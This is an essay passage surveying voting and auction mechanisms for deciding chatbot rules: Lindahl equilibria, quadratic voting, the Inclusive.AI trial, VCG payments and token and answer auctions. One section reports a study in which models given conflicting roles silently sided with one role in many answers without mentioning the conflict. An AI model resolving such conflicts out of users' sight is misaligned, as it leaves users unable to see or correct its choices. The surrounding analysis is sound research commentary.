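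The choice disappears in some related markets. Tao and Zheng (2025), in *Fisher Meets Lindahl*, study a group that divides a fixed sum among shared projects. They prove that a Lindahl equilibrium maximises Nash welfare whenever doubling every project doubles the value each person gets. If people's gains diminish in some other way, the equilibrium still achieves at least 69% of the maximum. Their proof matches each market for shared goods with a Fisher market in which prices and quantities swap places. They also use this match to adapt Fisher-market methods for adjusting prices step by step, some of which are new for shared goods.

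The main reason to want a Lindahl equilibrium is that it lies in the core, which means that no group could do better with its share of the budget. Duncan Foley proved this in 1970, and *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose 100 people with one token each decide how to spend a public budget. At equilibrium they spend all 100 tokens, and prices are such that no other use of the money would bring in more tokens per dollar. A plan costing 30% of the budget would therefore bring in at most 30 tokens. Anyone who prefers that plan would have chosen it if they could afford it, so its price to them must be more than one token. Fewer than 30 people can therefore prefer it. This means that a group of 30, which would be entitled to 30% of the money, has no way to spend that share that all its members would prefer.

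When people choose rules for a chatbot through a market, they divide up the probability that each rule is chosen. Garg and colleagues show that their pairwise equilibrium is a Lindahl equilibrium, so it also lies in the core. This guarantees a bloc of 30% of users who agree on everything at least 30% of the greatest benefit it could get, whereas under majority voting the bloc could lose every vote.

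*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, 2026) applies a related test to real preferences about AI, using data from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. A top-ten list fails the test if more than roughly a tenth of users prefer the same excluded model to all ten. The standard way of ranking models can fail on the LMArena data, and the paper's proposed alternative comes much closer to passing. However, users can each pick their own favourite from a leaderboard, so the test is of little use for judging a rule that binds them all.

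### When people can only rank the options

Most people would struggle to say that one rule is worth 1.1 times another, but they can usually say which they prefer. The usual proof that a Lindahl equilibrium exists fails when people give only rankings. A person buys their favourite option while it is within their budget, but drops it entirely once its price rises slightly above that. Because demand can jump in this way, there may be no prices at which everyone's choices agree.

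Song and Nguyen smooth out the jumps by giving people random incomes. Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c, where a costs 1/2 and b and c cost 1/3 each, and their income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They buy a half of the time, b a sixth of the time, and nothing the remaining third. A small change in price now changes these chances only slightly. Using random incomes and a looser requirement for people's choices to match, Song and Nguyen prove that an equilibrium always exists.

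They pay for it with weaker guarantees. In the exact core, at most 10% of people can prefer an alternative that would cost 10% of the budget. Song and Nguyen allow some multiple of that figure and choose the outcome by lottery. In each draw the guarantee covers only some of the voters, but every voter has a good chance of being among them:

| Chance that a given voter is covered | Share of all voters who may be covered and still prefer an alternative costing 10% of the budget |
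|---|---|
| At least 63% | 20% |
| At least 95% | 40% |

Song and Nguyen also prove a guarantee for a single definite outcome that covers everybody. The multiple is then 6.24, down from the previous 32. This guarantee is still loose, since up to 62% of people might prefer an alternative that costs a tenth of the budget, and it rules out nothing for alternatives costing more than about 16% of the budget. No method can guarantee a multiple below 2 without a lottery. If a computer must be able to find the outcome quickly, the multiple rises to 11.6, and even that requires a manageable number of alternatives to compare. All of these results are worst-case theorems, and they did not test how typical groups would fare.

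They also assume that any two outcomes can be merged into one that everyone likes at least as much as either. This is reasonable for a list of parks and libraries. Song and Nguyen suggest that it also suits text written by AI on behalf of a group, where length takes the place of monetary cost and merging means combining two statements. It might also suit a constitution with limited room for principles, if no one objects to an extra principle except for the space it takes up. But no merger of "discuss abortion freely" and "never discuss abortion" would please both sides. The method could help decide which widely acceptable principles get into a short document, but it can't settle the direct conflicts that Garg and colleagues set out to solve.

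Choosing a list of principles is easier if people can put numbers on their preferences. *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (2025) notes that a Lindahl equilibrium always exists when no item can exceed 100% and each person's value for a set of items is the sum of their values for the individual items, and that a computer can find it quickly. But the equilibrium may include some principles only partially, such as at 40%.

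### What a 70% rule could mean for a model

Garg and colleagues read a divided outcome either as a random draw or as a split of something divisible, such as how much money a city gives a project. They don't say what it would mean for a model to have a rule at 70%. The interpretation below draws on research into how models handle disagreement.

One option is for the developer to pick a rule by random draw and let it stand until the next update. The smaller side would have a fair chance, but if it lost, it would get nothing, perhaps for a long time. Alternatively, the model could draw again in every conversation. Language models already choose their words partly at random, and Halpern and colleagues describe ways to train several reward models for different groups of people and sample from the resulting behaviours.

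Researchers who favour random answers disagree about what the odds should be. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends maximal lotteries because they are the only random voting rule that meets the main conditions in Arrow's theorem, once these are restated for probabilities. But when one option beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery always picks it, so in a 70–30 split the smaller side has no chance of getting its choice. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead train a model to reflect each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On a single issue, the pairwise market would do the same.

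The weakness of drawing again each time is that users can repeat the question. If a model gives the frank answer 30% of the time, someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of seeing it. People who bought a 70% chance of guarded answers would therefore get much less than that. Any chance above zero of giving bomb-making instructions would soon amount to permission. Training might also remove the split. According to Halpern and colleagues, pushing a model harder towards high-scoring answers tends to concentrate its behaviour on a few of them, even when the reward supports a wider range.

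A middle setting avoids the repeated questions. The model could answer the drug-dose question and attach a warning whose length depends on the probability each side bought. This suits matters of degree, but the prices would be wrong unless people value the middle setting as much as the equivalent gamble. Someone who needs the dose may find 70% of an answer useless, while someone who hates uncertainty may much prefer it to a random draw.

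It may also be difficult to get a model to stay in the middle. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models two opposing roles at once, such as a buyer and a seller, with equal authority and no rule for resolving conflicts. The models took one side in 45% of their answers, compromised in 30%, gave separate answers for the two roles in 23% and refused in 2%. Of the compromises, 35% still leaned one way. In the buyer and seller case, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer. Half of all answers never mentioned a conflict, although the models nearly always acknowledged one when asked directly. These were small and mid-sized models working from a prompt, and an AI model scored the answers. A larger model trained for the purpose might do better, but writing "balance both views" into a prompt doesn't guarantee a balanced result.

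The remaining option is to vary the behaviour by context. A model might be frank on a service for nurses and guarded in an app for teenagers, with the mix of contexts set so that 70% of all answers are frank. This can be better for everyone than a coin toss if the two sides care about different contexts, because it splits one issue into several that they can trade. But it also gives a lot of power to whoever draws the boundaries between contexts, and users can lie about which context they belong in, as when a teenager claims to be a nurse. Halpern and colleagues also mention matching the behaviour to each user's stated preference. That would make the shared decision a private one again, which doesn't help people who object to what the model tells others.

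*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) draws similar distinctions. A model shows distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. It shows steerable pluralism if it faithfully adopts a perspective the user specifies, and Overton pluralism if it presents a range of views that people hold. Success at one is not evidence of success at another. A market's organiser therefore has to say how a 70% share will affect the model's answers before anyone spends credits, because people might spend many credits on one version and none on the others.

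When there are many issues to decide, another way to avoid splitting each rule is to let each group win some issues outright and lose others. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) studies this approach, with one definite outcome for each issue. Ideally, each of n people would get at least 1/n of what they would get if every decision went their way. No method can guarantee this, since two people who disagree about a single issue can't both win it. But if the definite outcome with the highest Nash welfare is chosen, each person would reach their fair share if one issue changed in their favour. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) adds a test based on prices for cases where some combinations of decisions are impossible. Everyone has the same budget and pays only towards decisions they agree with, and no group may have enough left over to buy a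 change that all its members want.

This seems more workable for an AI model than a rule that holds 70% of the time, because users could read the rules and know what to expect. A tenth of the users might then decide roughly a tenth of the rules. They would presumably spend their credits on the rules they cared about most, which could include some that the other nine-tenths find intolerable.

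## Quadratic voting on how an AI should behave

Unlike a market with equal budgets, quadratic voting is designed so that a minority wins only if its total strength of preference exceeds the majority's. Casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so people with stronger preferences can buy more votes, but each additional vote costs more than the last. The side with more votes wins outright, so nobody has to decide what a 70% rule would mean.

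In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) make the political case for quadratic voting. They argue that the usual protections for an outvoted minority, such as supermajority requirements and rights enforced by judges, tend to cause gridlock or corruption. A developer could face the same gridlock if every change to a chatbot's rules needed the approval of 80% of users, because slightly more than a fifth of them could block any change.

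### Why the price is a square

One vote costs 1 credit and two votes cost 4, so the second vote costs 3 more credits. The third costs another 5 and the fourth another 7. Suppose a user values frank medical answers at 100 credits and believes that each vote adds 2 percentage points to the chance of getting them. Each vote is then worth 2 credits, so the user buys the first for 1 credit and declines the second at 3. For a user who values frank answers at 200 credits, each vote is worth 4 credits, so that user buys two votes, twice as many for an outcome valued twice as much.

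In general, if a voter gains u when their side wins and believes each vote adds p to its chance of winning, then v votes bring an expected gain of upv and cost v². As v increases, the expected gain rises at a constant rate of u × p and the cost rises at a rate of 2v. The voter's net gain, upv − v², is largest when these rates are equal, at v = up/2. If everyone has the same estimate of p, votes are proportional to u, so counting the votes adds up the strength of people's preferences.

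Suppose 60 people value frank answers at 100 credits each and 40 people value guarded answers at 200 credits each. Frank answers win a majority vote by 60 to 40. In a quadratic vote, if each person expects a vote to raise their side's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, as before, the 60 cast one vote each and the 40 cast two each. Guarded answers then win by 80 to 60, and they also have the higher total value. If the 40 valued guarded answers at only 140 credits each, they would cast 56 votes in total and lose.

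Other pricing rules can pick the wrong side. If v votes cost v³, the number of votes a person buys would grow only with the square root of u. The 40 would then cast about 57 votes for every 60 on the other side, and frank answers would win. A price close to a flat rate gives too much weight to strong preferences. If v votes cost v to the power of 1.1, someone who cared twice as much as everyone else would buy 1,024 times as many votes as each of them, enough to outvote a thousand people. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, proved that the square is the only pricing rule that always picks the side with the higher total value, for any set of values and any number of voters. The theorem assumes that everyone shares the same p.

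### What happens in a large group

Real voters won't all agree on p. If the 40 thought a vote counted half as much as the 60 did, they would buy one vote each and lose. So in a more technical paper, *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) dropped the assumption and worked out what rational voters would believe. Their theorem has conditions of its own:

- The group chooses between two options. Voters pay in money and can buy any fraction of a vote.
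- People's values are independent draws from one smooth, bounded distribution. Everyone knows the distribution, but each person knows only their own value.
- A very close vote leads to something between the two outcomes, as when a narrow winner has to form a coalition.
- Each person buys the number of votes that maximises their own expected gain after paying.

Under these conditions, the expected loss compared with always choosing the more valuable option shrinks towards zero as the group grows. According to the 2018 paper, making the group ten times as large cuts the share lost to about a tenth in most cases.

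The proof depends on rare voters with extreme views. Suppose supporters of frank answers have more at stake overall. If they felt certain of winning, they would have no reason to pay for votes, and a single determined opponent could buy the result. At equilibrium, they therefore buy just enough votes between them to make this too expensive for almost anyone. The total margin they need stays about the same however large the group is, so in a group of a million each supporter buys only a tiny fraction of a vote. If the range of in-between outcomes is narrow, someone with extreme enough views will occasionally still pay to overturn the result. But the chance that the group contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so the loss disappears as the group grows.

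Chatbot users are unlikely to meet these conditions. Their views are not independent, since people in the same party or religion tend to agree and a scandal can move everyone at once. Hardly any of them would calculate p. Lalley and Weyl point to work that relaxes some of the conditions, allowing for an unknown distribution, collusion and imperfectly rational voters. The estimated losses were nearly always very small, but they relied on approximations, not theorems. In simulations of smaller groups, quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percentage points, whereas majority voting could lose nearly everything. In laboratory experiments, people's votes were roughly proportional to their values, with some noise. Even so, Lalley and Weyl advise against using the method for high-stakes politics until it has had more trials on a smaller scale.

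### When credits replace money

Credits keep rich users from buying more say, but they also change what the votes measure.

In the 2018 paper, people can save credits for many later votes, none of which matters much on its own. A credit then has a steady value, and someone who cares little about today's rule can save for one they care about more. The paper also assumes that society considers the initial division of credits fair, so a benefit worth 10 credits counts the same whoever receives it.

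In a one-off ballot, by contrast, leftover credits are worthless. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this kind of vote for a choice among several options. Everyone gets the same budget, and the squares of a person's votes can't add up to more than that budget. The same limit works for a ballot with several separate rules. A user with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one rule, 7 on each of two (using 98 credits), or 5 on each of four.

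If someone values winning the vote on one rule at 60 and on another at 80, and a vote has the same chance of changing the result on each, their best choice is to cast 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, spending all 100 credits (36 + 64). Someone who values the two rules at 6 and 8 would cast the same votes despite caring only a tenth as much, so the votes no longer show how much people care overall.

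This matters for the 60 people who want frank answers and the 40 who want guarded ones. The 40 still care twice as much about that rule, but whether they win now depends on what else is on the ballot:

| What is on the ballot | Votes for frank answers | Votes for guarded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only this rule | 600 | 400 |
| A second rule, which each person values as much as this one | 420 | 280 |
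| A second rule, which the 60 value at 2 and the 40 at 1 | 268 | 358 |

In the first row, everyone spends all their credits on the only thing available, so the result matches a majority vote. The minority wins only in the third row, where the 60 have something they would rather spend their credits on. Georgescu and colleagues argue that results for quadratic voting without a budget also hold for large groups with a budget, since each person would need to spend very little. This seems doubtful, because people with no other use for their credits will spend them all, however little they care.

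A budget limits the power of fanatics, since nobody with 100 credits can cast more than 10 votes on a rule. If the ballot has 4 rules, someone who cares about all of them equally casts 5 votes on each, so a voter who spends every credit on one rule has twice as much influence on it. With 25 rules, the voter who cares about all of them equally casts 2 votes on each, and the single-minded voter has five times as much influence. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore strengthen intense minorities by adding rules.

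The rising price also encourages people to spread their credits across topics. In the ten-topic market with one price per issue, everyone spent everything on the one topic where they disagreed with everyone else. In a quadratic vote with the same p for every topic, they would cast about 3 votes on each, and the majority would win all ten. However, Garg and colleagues think quadratic voting would also fail in similar examples.

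Georgescu and colleagues proved that when there are three or more options, people can sometimes do better by giving more votes to another option than to their favourite. A user who would most like the chatbot to refuse medical questions, but expects that option to lose, has a reason to buy votes for guarded answers instead. Georgescu and colleagues worry more about collusion, in which people divide their vote purchases among themselves so that each pays less.

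### A trial with 114 Americans

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research combining the two fields, finds only limited work on governing AI through the kind of token voting that DAOs use. Its example is Inclusive.AI, a platform where members of the public discuss a model's behaviour and then vote on how to change it.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) used the platform to ask 114 people how a multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, should interpret political videos. They recruited the participants through CloudResearch, an online research panel, and paid them $30 each. All were adults living in the United States who already used generative AI. About half were Democrats, 22% were Republicans, and nobody was over 54, so the sample was not representative of the public.

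Participants read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They told a chatbot what they thought of the interpretation, then discussed it in a live group chat. Many complained that the model had missed how heated the debate was, while others liked having the facts without the arguing. They then voted on four options, which the researchers had drawn from a pilot with 20 people: keep the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, include a way for users to send feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions. Voting stayed open for 48 hours.

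The platform randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, which differed in two ways, one of them being the voting method. Half of the groups used quadratic voting, where the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so 4 tokens buy 2 votes. The other half divided their voting power among the options with no square root applied. The published paper calls this second method "weighted" voting in its method section but "ranked" voting in its results and tables. A preprint by the same team, *From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), calls it "weighted ranking". "Weighted" is the better name, since participants divided their voting power among the options rather than ranking them.

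The groups also differed in how many tokens people had. In two groups everyone had the same number, while in the other two a fifth of the participants, whom the researchers called early adopters, held 80% of the tokens. Each early adopter had 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary participant, but quadratic voting gives them only 4 times as many votes. In a group of 30 where each person backs a single option, the six early adopters would have 80% of the votes under weighted voting and 50% under quadratic voting.

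| Group | People | Average rating (1–5) | Keep the model | More facts | User feedback | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 3.89 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 4.17 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 3.96 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 3.93 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

The percentages are the average shares of tokens that people gave to each option, and they don't quite add up to 100. All four groups ranked the options the same way, with more facts first and emotions second. These allocations don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that voting methods significantly influenced outcomes. Even the biggest difference, 43% against 33% for more facts, could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

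Sharma and colleagues also conclude that early adopters swayed the results, because support for user feedback and support for analysing emotions were closer together in the 20/80 groups. But the averages can't show the effect of the early adopters' extra tokens, because they count each participant once regardless of how many tokens that person held.

The paper presents the ratings as satisfaction with the voting process, but according to the preprint they are answers to a narrower statement, that the process was good at maintaining order. The highest score, 4.17, came from the group with quadratic voting and very unequal tokens, and the lowest, 3.89, from the group with quadratic voting and equal tokens. All four scores are close to 4, so they are weak evidence for any of the designs.

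The main regression result is about a different statement, that the distribution of voting power would not lead to unexpected outcomes. Agreement was 0.48 points higher with quadratic voting (P = 0.013) and 0.40 points higher with equal tokens (P = 0.038). When the researchers allowed the two factors to interact, the combination had an additional effect of 1.15 points (P = 0.002).

Because the groups were almost the same size, the four averages can be roughly reconstructed from these figures. The group with both quadratic voting and equal tokens comes out about one point above each of the others, which are nearly equal. So neither quadratic voting nor equal tokens made people more confident on its own. It isn't obvious why only the combination would help, and the study is small, so someone should repeat it before relying on this result. The researchers also asked about nine features of the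 vote and ten aspects of democracy, and with that many comparisons one or two would probably fall below P = 0.05 by chance.

According to the abstract, quadratic voting also strengthened people's sense of liberal democracy and political equality. For political equality, the published results give a figure only for equal tokens, which unsurprisingly raised the rating, by 0.81 points (P < 0.001). The questions also matched the vote only loosely, since one asked whether wealthy people have more political influence than ordinary citizens, which sounds like a question about the country.

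Some participants understood the rule and liked it. One approved of "the square thing" because someone with more tokens would get only the square root of their advantage. Others doubted that any company would act on the result. Participants would currently have little way to check, because methods for proving how a developer trained a model are far from ready for the most advanced systems (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

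The study measured how people felt about the process and how they divided their tokens. Nobody changed a model to follow the votes, so it is unknown whether the winning option would have served people better. The study also didn't separately measure how strongly people felt about each option, so it can't show whether quadratic voting picked the option that mattered most to them, which is the main reason to use it.

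### Four California propositions

*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) reports a survey experiment outside AI that did include such a measure. In May 2016, the researchers recruited 647 Californians online to vote on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for the state's November ballot, on bilingual teaching, police checks on immigration status, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote on each proposal, then divided 100 points among the four by how important each was to them. To give the votes some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposal that passed.

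About half of the participants then used quadratic voting, which left 313 usable responses. Earlier surveys had relied on special software and a training video, so Casella and Sanchez simplified the method. People could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2, each on a different measure. This is close to exact quadratic voting with 4 credits, where the weights would be 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. (Designers elsewhere have also worked on making vote budgets easier to use. Wellings and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, compared screens that help voters keep track of their tokens, but tested them on ordinary point budgets and only argued that the findings extend to quadratic voting.)

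Quadratic voting gave the same result as majority voting on all four measures. The immigration measure came closest to a different result, losing 136 to 130 under majority voting and 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

Because a single electorate provides limited evidence, the researchers simulated 10,000 more by drawing people at random from their sample. They tried four assumptions about how people use their votes, one of which was that people vote as they did in the survey. On average, quadratic voting let a minority win at least one measure in 30% of the simulated electorates. The researchers scored each method on a scale where 0% is as good as a coin toss and 100% means that every measure goes to the side that gave it more points. Quadratic voting scored 98% and majority voting 94%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

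Majority voting left little room for improvement here. When simulated people voted as they had in the survey, quadratic voting made up 64% of the shortfall. But in 36% of the electorates where a minority won something, the group ended up worse off than under majority voting. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent chose the single heaviest vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24%, given the points they had assigned.

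The other half of the participants tried storable votes, a simpler method that gives everyone one ordinary vote on each measure and one bonus vote to use on any of them. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the two samples and simulated both methods, majority voting scored 89%, storable votes 94% and quadratic voting 97%. Those differences were not statistically significant either. A single bonus vote is much easier to explain to millions of chatbot users than quadratic voting's rising price per vote, so a developer might reasonably try storable votes first.

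## Auctions in which stakeholders pay to shape a model's answers

In a one-off quadratic vote, leftover credits are worthless, so people spend them all, however little they care. But people can spend leftover money on other things, so some researchers propose charging real money for influence over a model's answers. They would set prices that give people no reason to lie about how much they care.

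### A charge equal to the harm done

The best-known price of this kind is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It charges each person for the loss their participation imposes on everyone else.

Suppose a developer has to choose between frank medical answers (policy X) and guarded ones (policy Y). Stakeholder A would gain $5 from X, while stakeholders B and C would gain $3 and $1 from Y. The developer asks all three for these figures and chooses X, because its total is $5 against $4 for Y. Without A, the developer would have chosen Y, and B and C would have been better off by $4 in total. A therefore pays $4 and keeps a net gain of $1. B and C pay nothing, because X would have won without either of them.

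A gains nothing by exaggerating. A's charge depends only on what B and C reported, so A pays 4 after reporting 5 and would pay the same after reporting 500. If A reported less than 4, Y would win and A would miss out on the net gain of 1. Exaggeration changes the result only when it makes a losing option win, and the exaggerator then pays more than the win is worth to them. If A really valued X at 3 but claimed 5, X would win and A would pay 4 for something worth 3. B could make Y win by claiming 10, but would then pay A's loss of 5 minus C's gain of 1, which is 4, for something worth 3.

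Provably, nobody acting alone can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report and however many options there are. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules without payments. However, B and C could gain by exaggerating together.

### Mixing models word by word

A chatbot's answer can vary in far more ways than a choice between two policies. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, started this line of research with an auction for advertisers who want to appear in the same piece of text. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), choosing each from a list of probabilities. In the token auction, each bidder supplies its own language model and one number as a bid. For every token, the auctioneer averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids:

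probability of a token = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

Here b₁ is the first bidder's bid and p₁ is the probability that the first bidder's model gives the token. Suppose the next word determines whether an answer will be frank or guarded. Bidder A bids 3, and A's model gives the frank word a probability of 80%. Bidder B bids 1, and B's model gives it 20%. The mixture gives the frank word a probability of (3 × 80% + 1 × 20%) / 4, or 65%.

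The payment follows the second-price auction, where the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The auctioneer draws a random number between 0 and 100 and picks the frank word if the number is below 65. If the number is 50, A pays 1, the bid needed to raise the frank word's probability to 50%. Without A's bid, that probability would have been B's 20%, and the auctioneer would have picked the guarded word. A pays nothing if the number is 10, because the frank word would have been picked anyway, or if it is 80, because the guarded word is picked. On average, A pays about 0.38 for this word.

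The main theorem limits how an auctioneer can combine the models. Dütting and colleagues want bidders to pay more if and only if they get a mixture they like better, and they want the others' bids never to reverse which of a bidder's own possible bids serves it best. They prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent to one in which a higher bid always moves the mixture towards what the bidder wants. A second theorem shows that every such auction has a threshold price like the one above if bidders prefer mixtures closer to their own model.

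The weighted average of the probabilities passes this test, but averaging their logarithms fails it. If two bidders both want a certain word half the time but disagree about the other words, equal bids can give that word a probability of 56%, which is higher than either wanted. This is a problem for using the auction for alignment, because averaging logarithms gives the same result as RLHF on a weighted average of the bidders' rewards, whereas the weighted average of the probabilities corresponds to training on their pooled text.

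The theorems also cover only the bids. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows each bidder's true model, because they find it implausible that anyone could usefully misreport one. But in the example, A could submit a model that gives the frank word 100%. The word's probability in the mixture would then be (3 × 100% + 1 × 20%) / 4 = 80%, which is what A wanted. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) make the same criticism in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, and add that a bidder could pay for most of a sentence and then lose the word that mattered, such as its own name or a "not".

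Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction with invented advertisers and no real bidding. They used a version of Google's Bard model to write one-sentence adverts at nine splits of the bids. For an airline and a holiday resort, the weighted average produced adverts for both when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. Averaging logarithms did so only between 45% and 50%. When the advertisers were two competitors, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort, neither method produced an advert for both, and the weighted average sometimes mixed up their names, producing "Gamma Resort" or "Beta Hotel". People who disagree about what a chatbot should say on abortion are probably more like the two competitors than the airline and the resort.

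### Reweighting whole answers

Soumalias and colleagues auction complete answers instead. In their mechanism, MOSAIC, each bidder reports a reward for each candidate answer, meaning what that answer is worth to the bidder. A reference model, trained to be useful, represents the interests of the user. Ideally, the chance of each possible answer would be proportional to:

(its probability under the reference model) × exp(sum of the bidders' rewards / τ)

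The number τ sets how far bids can shift the answers away from the reference model's. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the auction generates a limited number of candidates, such as 20, and picks one at random, with odds adjusted to match the formula. Soumalias and colleagues prove that the results approach the ideal as the number of candidates grows.

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two candidate answers, one frank and one guarded. A's reward is 2 for the frank answer and 0 for the guarded one, while B's is 0 for the frank answer and 1 for the guarded one. With τ at 1, the frank answer has a 73% chance of being chosen. Raising τ to 2 gives the reference model more weight, which moves the chance closer to even, at 62%.

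Each bidder's charge depends on what would have happened without them. The charge leaves an honest bidder with an average net gain of τ × log(average of exp(reward / τ)), where the average is over the answers that the other bidders' reports would have produced. The table shows what happens when A, whose true reward for the frank answer is 2, reports various numbers:

| A's report | Chance of a frank answer | A's average charge | A's average net gain |
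|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 (honest) | 73% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.07 | 0.83 |

The main theorem is that honest reporting is best on average, whatever the others report and however few candidates there are. Ordinary VCG payments don't guarantee this here because they work only if the organiser finds the outcome with the highest total value. Nobody can do that across all possible texts, and choosing a nearly optimal outcome instead can make lying worthwhile.

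Someone who doesn't bid in an ordinary auction loses nothing, but here the answer affects B even if B doesn't bid. By paying 0.08 on average, B raises the chance of a guarded answer from 12% to 27%.

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on the small open model Llama-2-7b-chat, with 50 questions, two invented advertisers per question and 25 runs of each. They compared candidate answers from the reference model with candidates from the same model when it was told what the advertisers sold. The informed model came closer to the ideal with 4 candidates than the uninformed one did with 20. The uninformed model almost never mentioned the advertisers, so generating more candidates didn't help the advertisers. Similarly, an opinion that appears in none of the candidates can't win, however much its supporters would pay, so whoever writes the model's instructions has a lot of power over the result.

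The researchers calculated the rewards in these tests from how much more likely an answer was under an advertiser's model than under the reference model. An answer ten times as likely got a reward of 2.3. These rewards were not sums of money, so to charge real people, somebody would have to decide how many dollars a given reward is worth.

### Training one model for several groups

The closest of the three designs to alignment is a mechanism for RLHF itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine departments of a company, or hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a single model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The developer then trains the model to maximise:

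sum over groups of (size × average reward) − penalty for moving away from the starting model

Each group pays a version of the VCG charge, which is the loss it causes the other groups, including any change in the penalty.

Suppose three people want a harmless chatbot and seven want a funny one. The developer can train a cautious model, a blend or a comedian. Leaving out the penalty, these are the totals:

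| Model | Value to each of the 3 | Value to each of the 7 | Total with honest sizes | Total if the 3 claim to be 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Blend | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Comedian | 0 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If everyone is honest, the comedian wins and the smaller group gets nothing. The smaller group could get the blend, worth 2.4 to it in total, by claiming two extra members. But the larger group's value would then drop from 7 to 4.2, and the smaller group would have to pay the difference of 2.8, leaving it 0.4 worse off than if it had told the truth.

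Sun and colleagues prove that if the developer charges nothing, a group can nearly always gain by lying. For example, a group that values every answer but prefers some to others can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. With the charge, a group does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. If the reward models contain small errors, a group might still gain a little by lying. For a group of 5, with errors of at most 0.01 per answer, the gain is at most 0.1. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers raters whose incentive to lie is limited rather than absent.

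Calculating the charge takes a lot of computation because the developer has to find out what the model would have been like without each group. With ten groups, this means ten extra rounds of training. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer could compare the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or the developer could stop the extra training early, which preserves the guarantee but might produce a negative charge, meaning the developer owes a group money.

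The method also works only when the goal is a sum. Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to Nash welfare or to training for the benefit of the worst-off. A developer who wants VCG payments therefore has to use the sum, which favoured frank answers in the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe even though they left Chloe worse off.

The experiments again used a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters and two simulated groups. In one task the groups disagreed over harmlessness and humour, and in the other over the faithfulness and general quality of summaries. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 each, or 7 and 3. To reduce training, the researchers trained one model per preference and blended them in various proportions. They then tested two lies, exaggerating a group's size and exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. Without charges, both lies benefited the group that told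 them. With charges, honesty was the best strategy in every case.

### Newer designs

Much of the later work is still about advertising. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the model to respond to bids, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds a separate auction for each segment of an answer and allows a segment to contain no advert. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) explores ways to run such auctions without the heavy computation of fully evaluating every possible output. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), advertisers buy adjustments to some of the model's neurons, the small units inside it that respond to particular things such as a brand, instead of bidding on text. So far the neuron method works for single answers but not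 for conversations.

Other work removes obstacles that would matter more to the public. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) spare people from naming dollar values by estimating them from choices between pairs of options. They calculate VCG payments from these estimates and prove that the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

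The proof assumes that the organiser knows how consistently each person chooses. This is a strong assumption because the organiser can infer how strongly people feel only from how consistent their comparisons are, so someone who answers carelessly looks the same as someone who hardly cares. Landolt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electricity market in which households shift their energy use, not on a language model.

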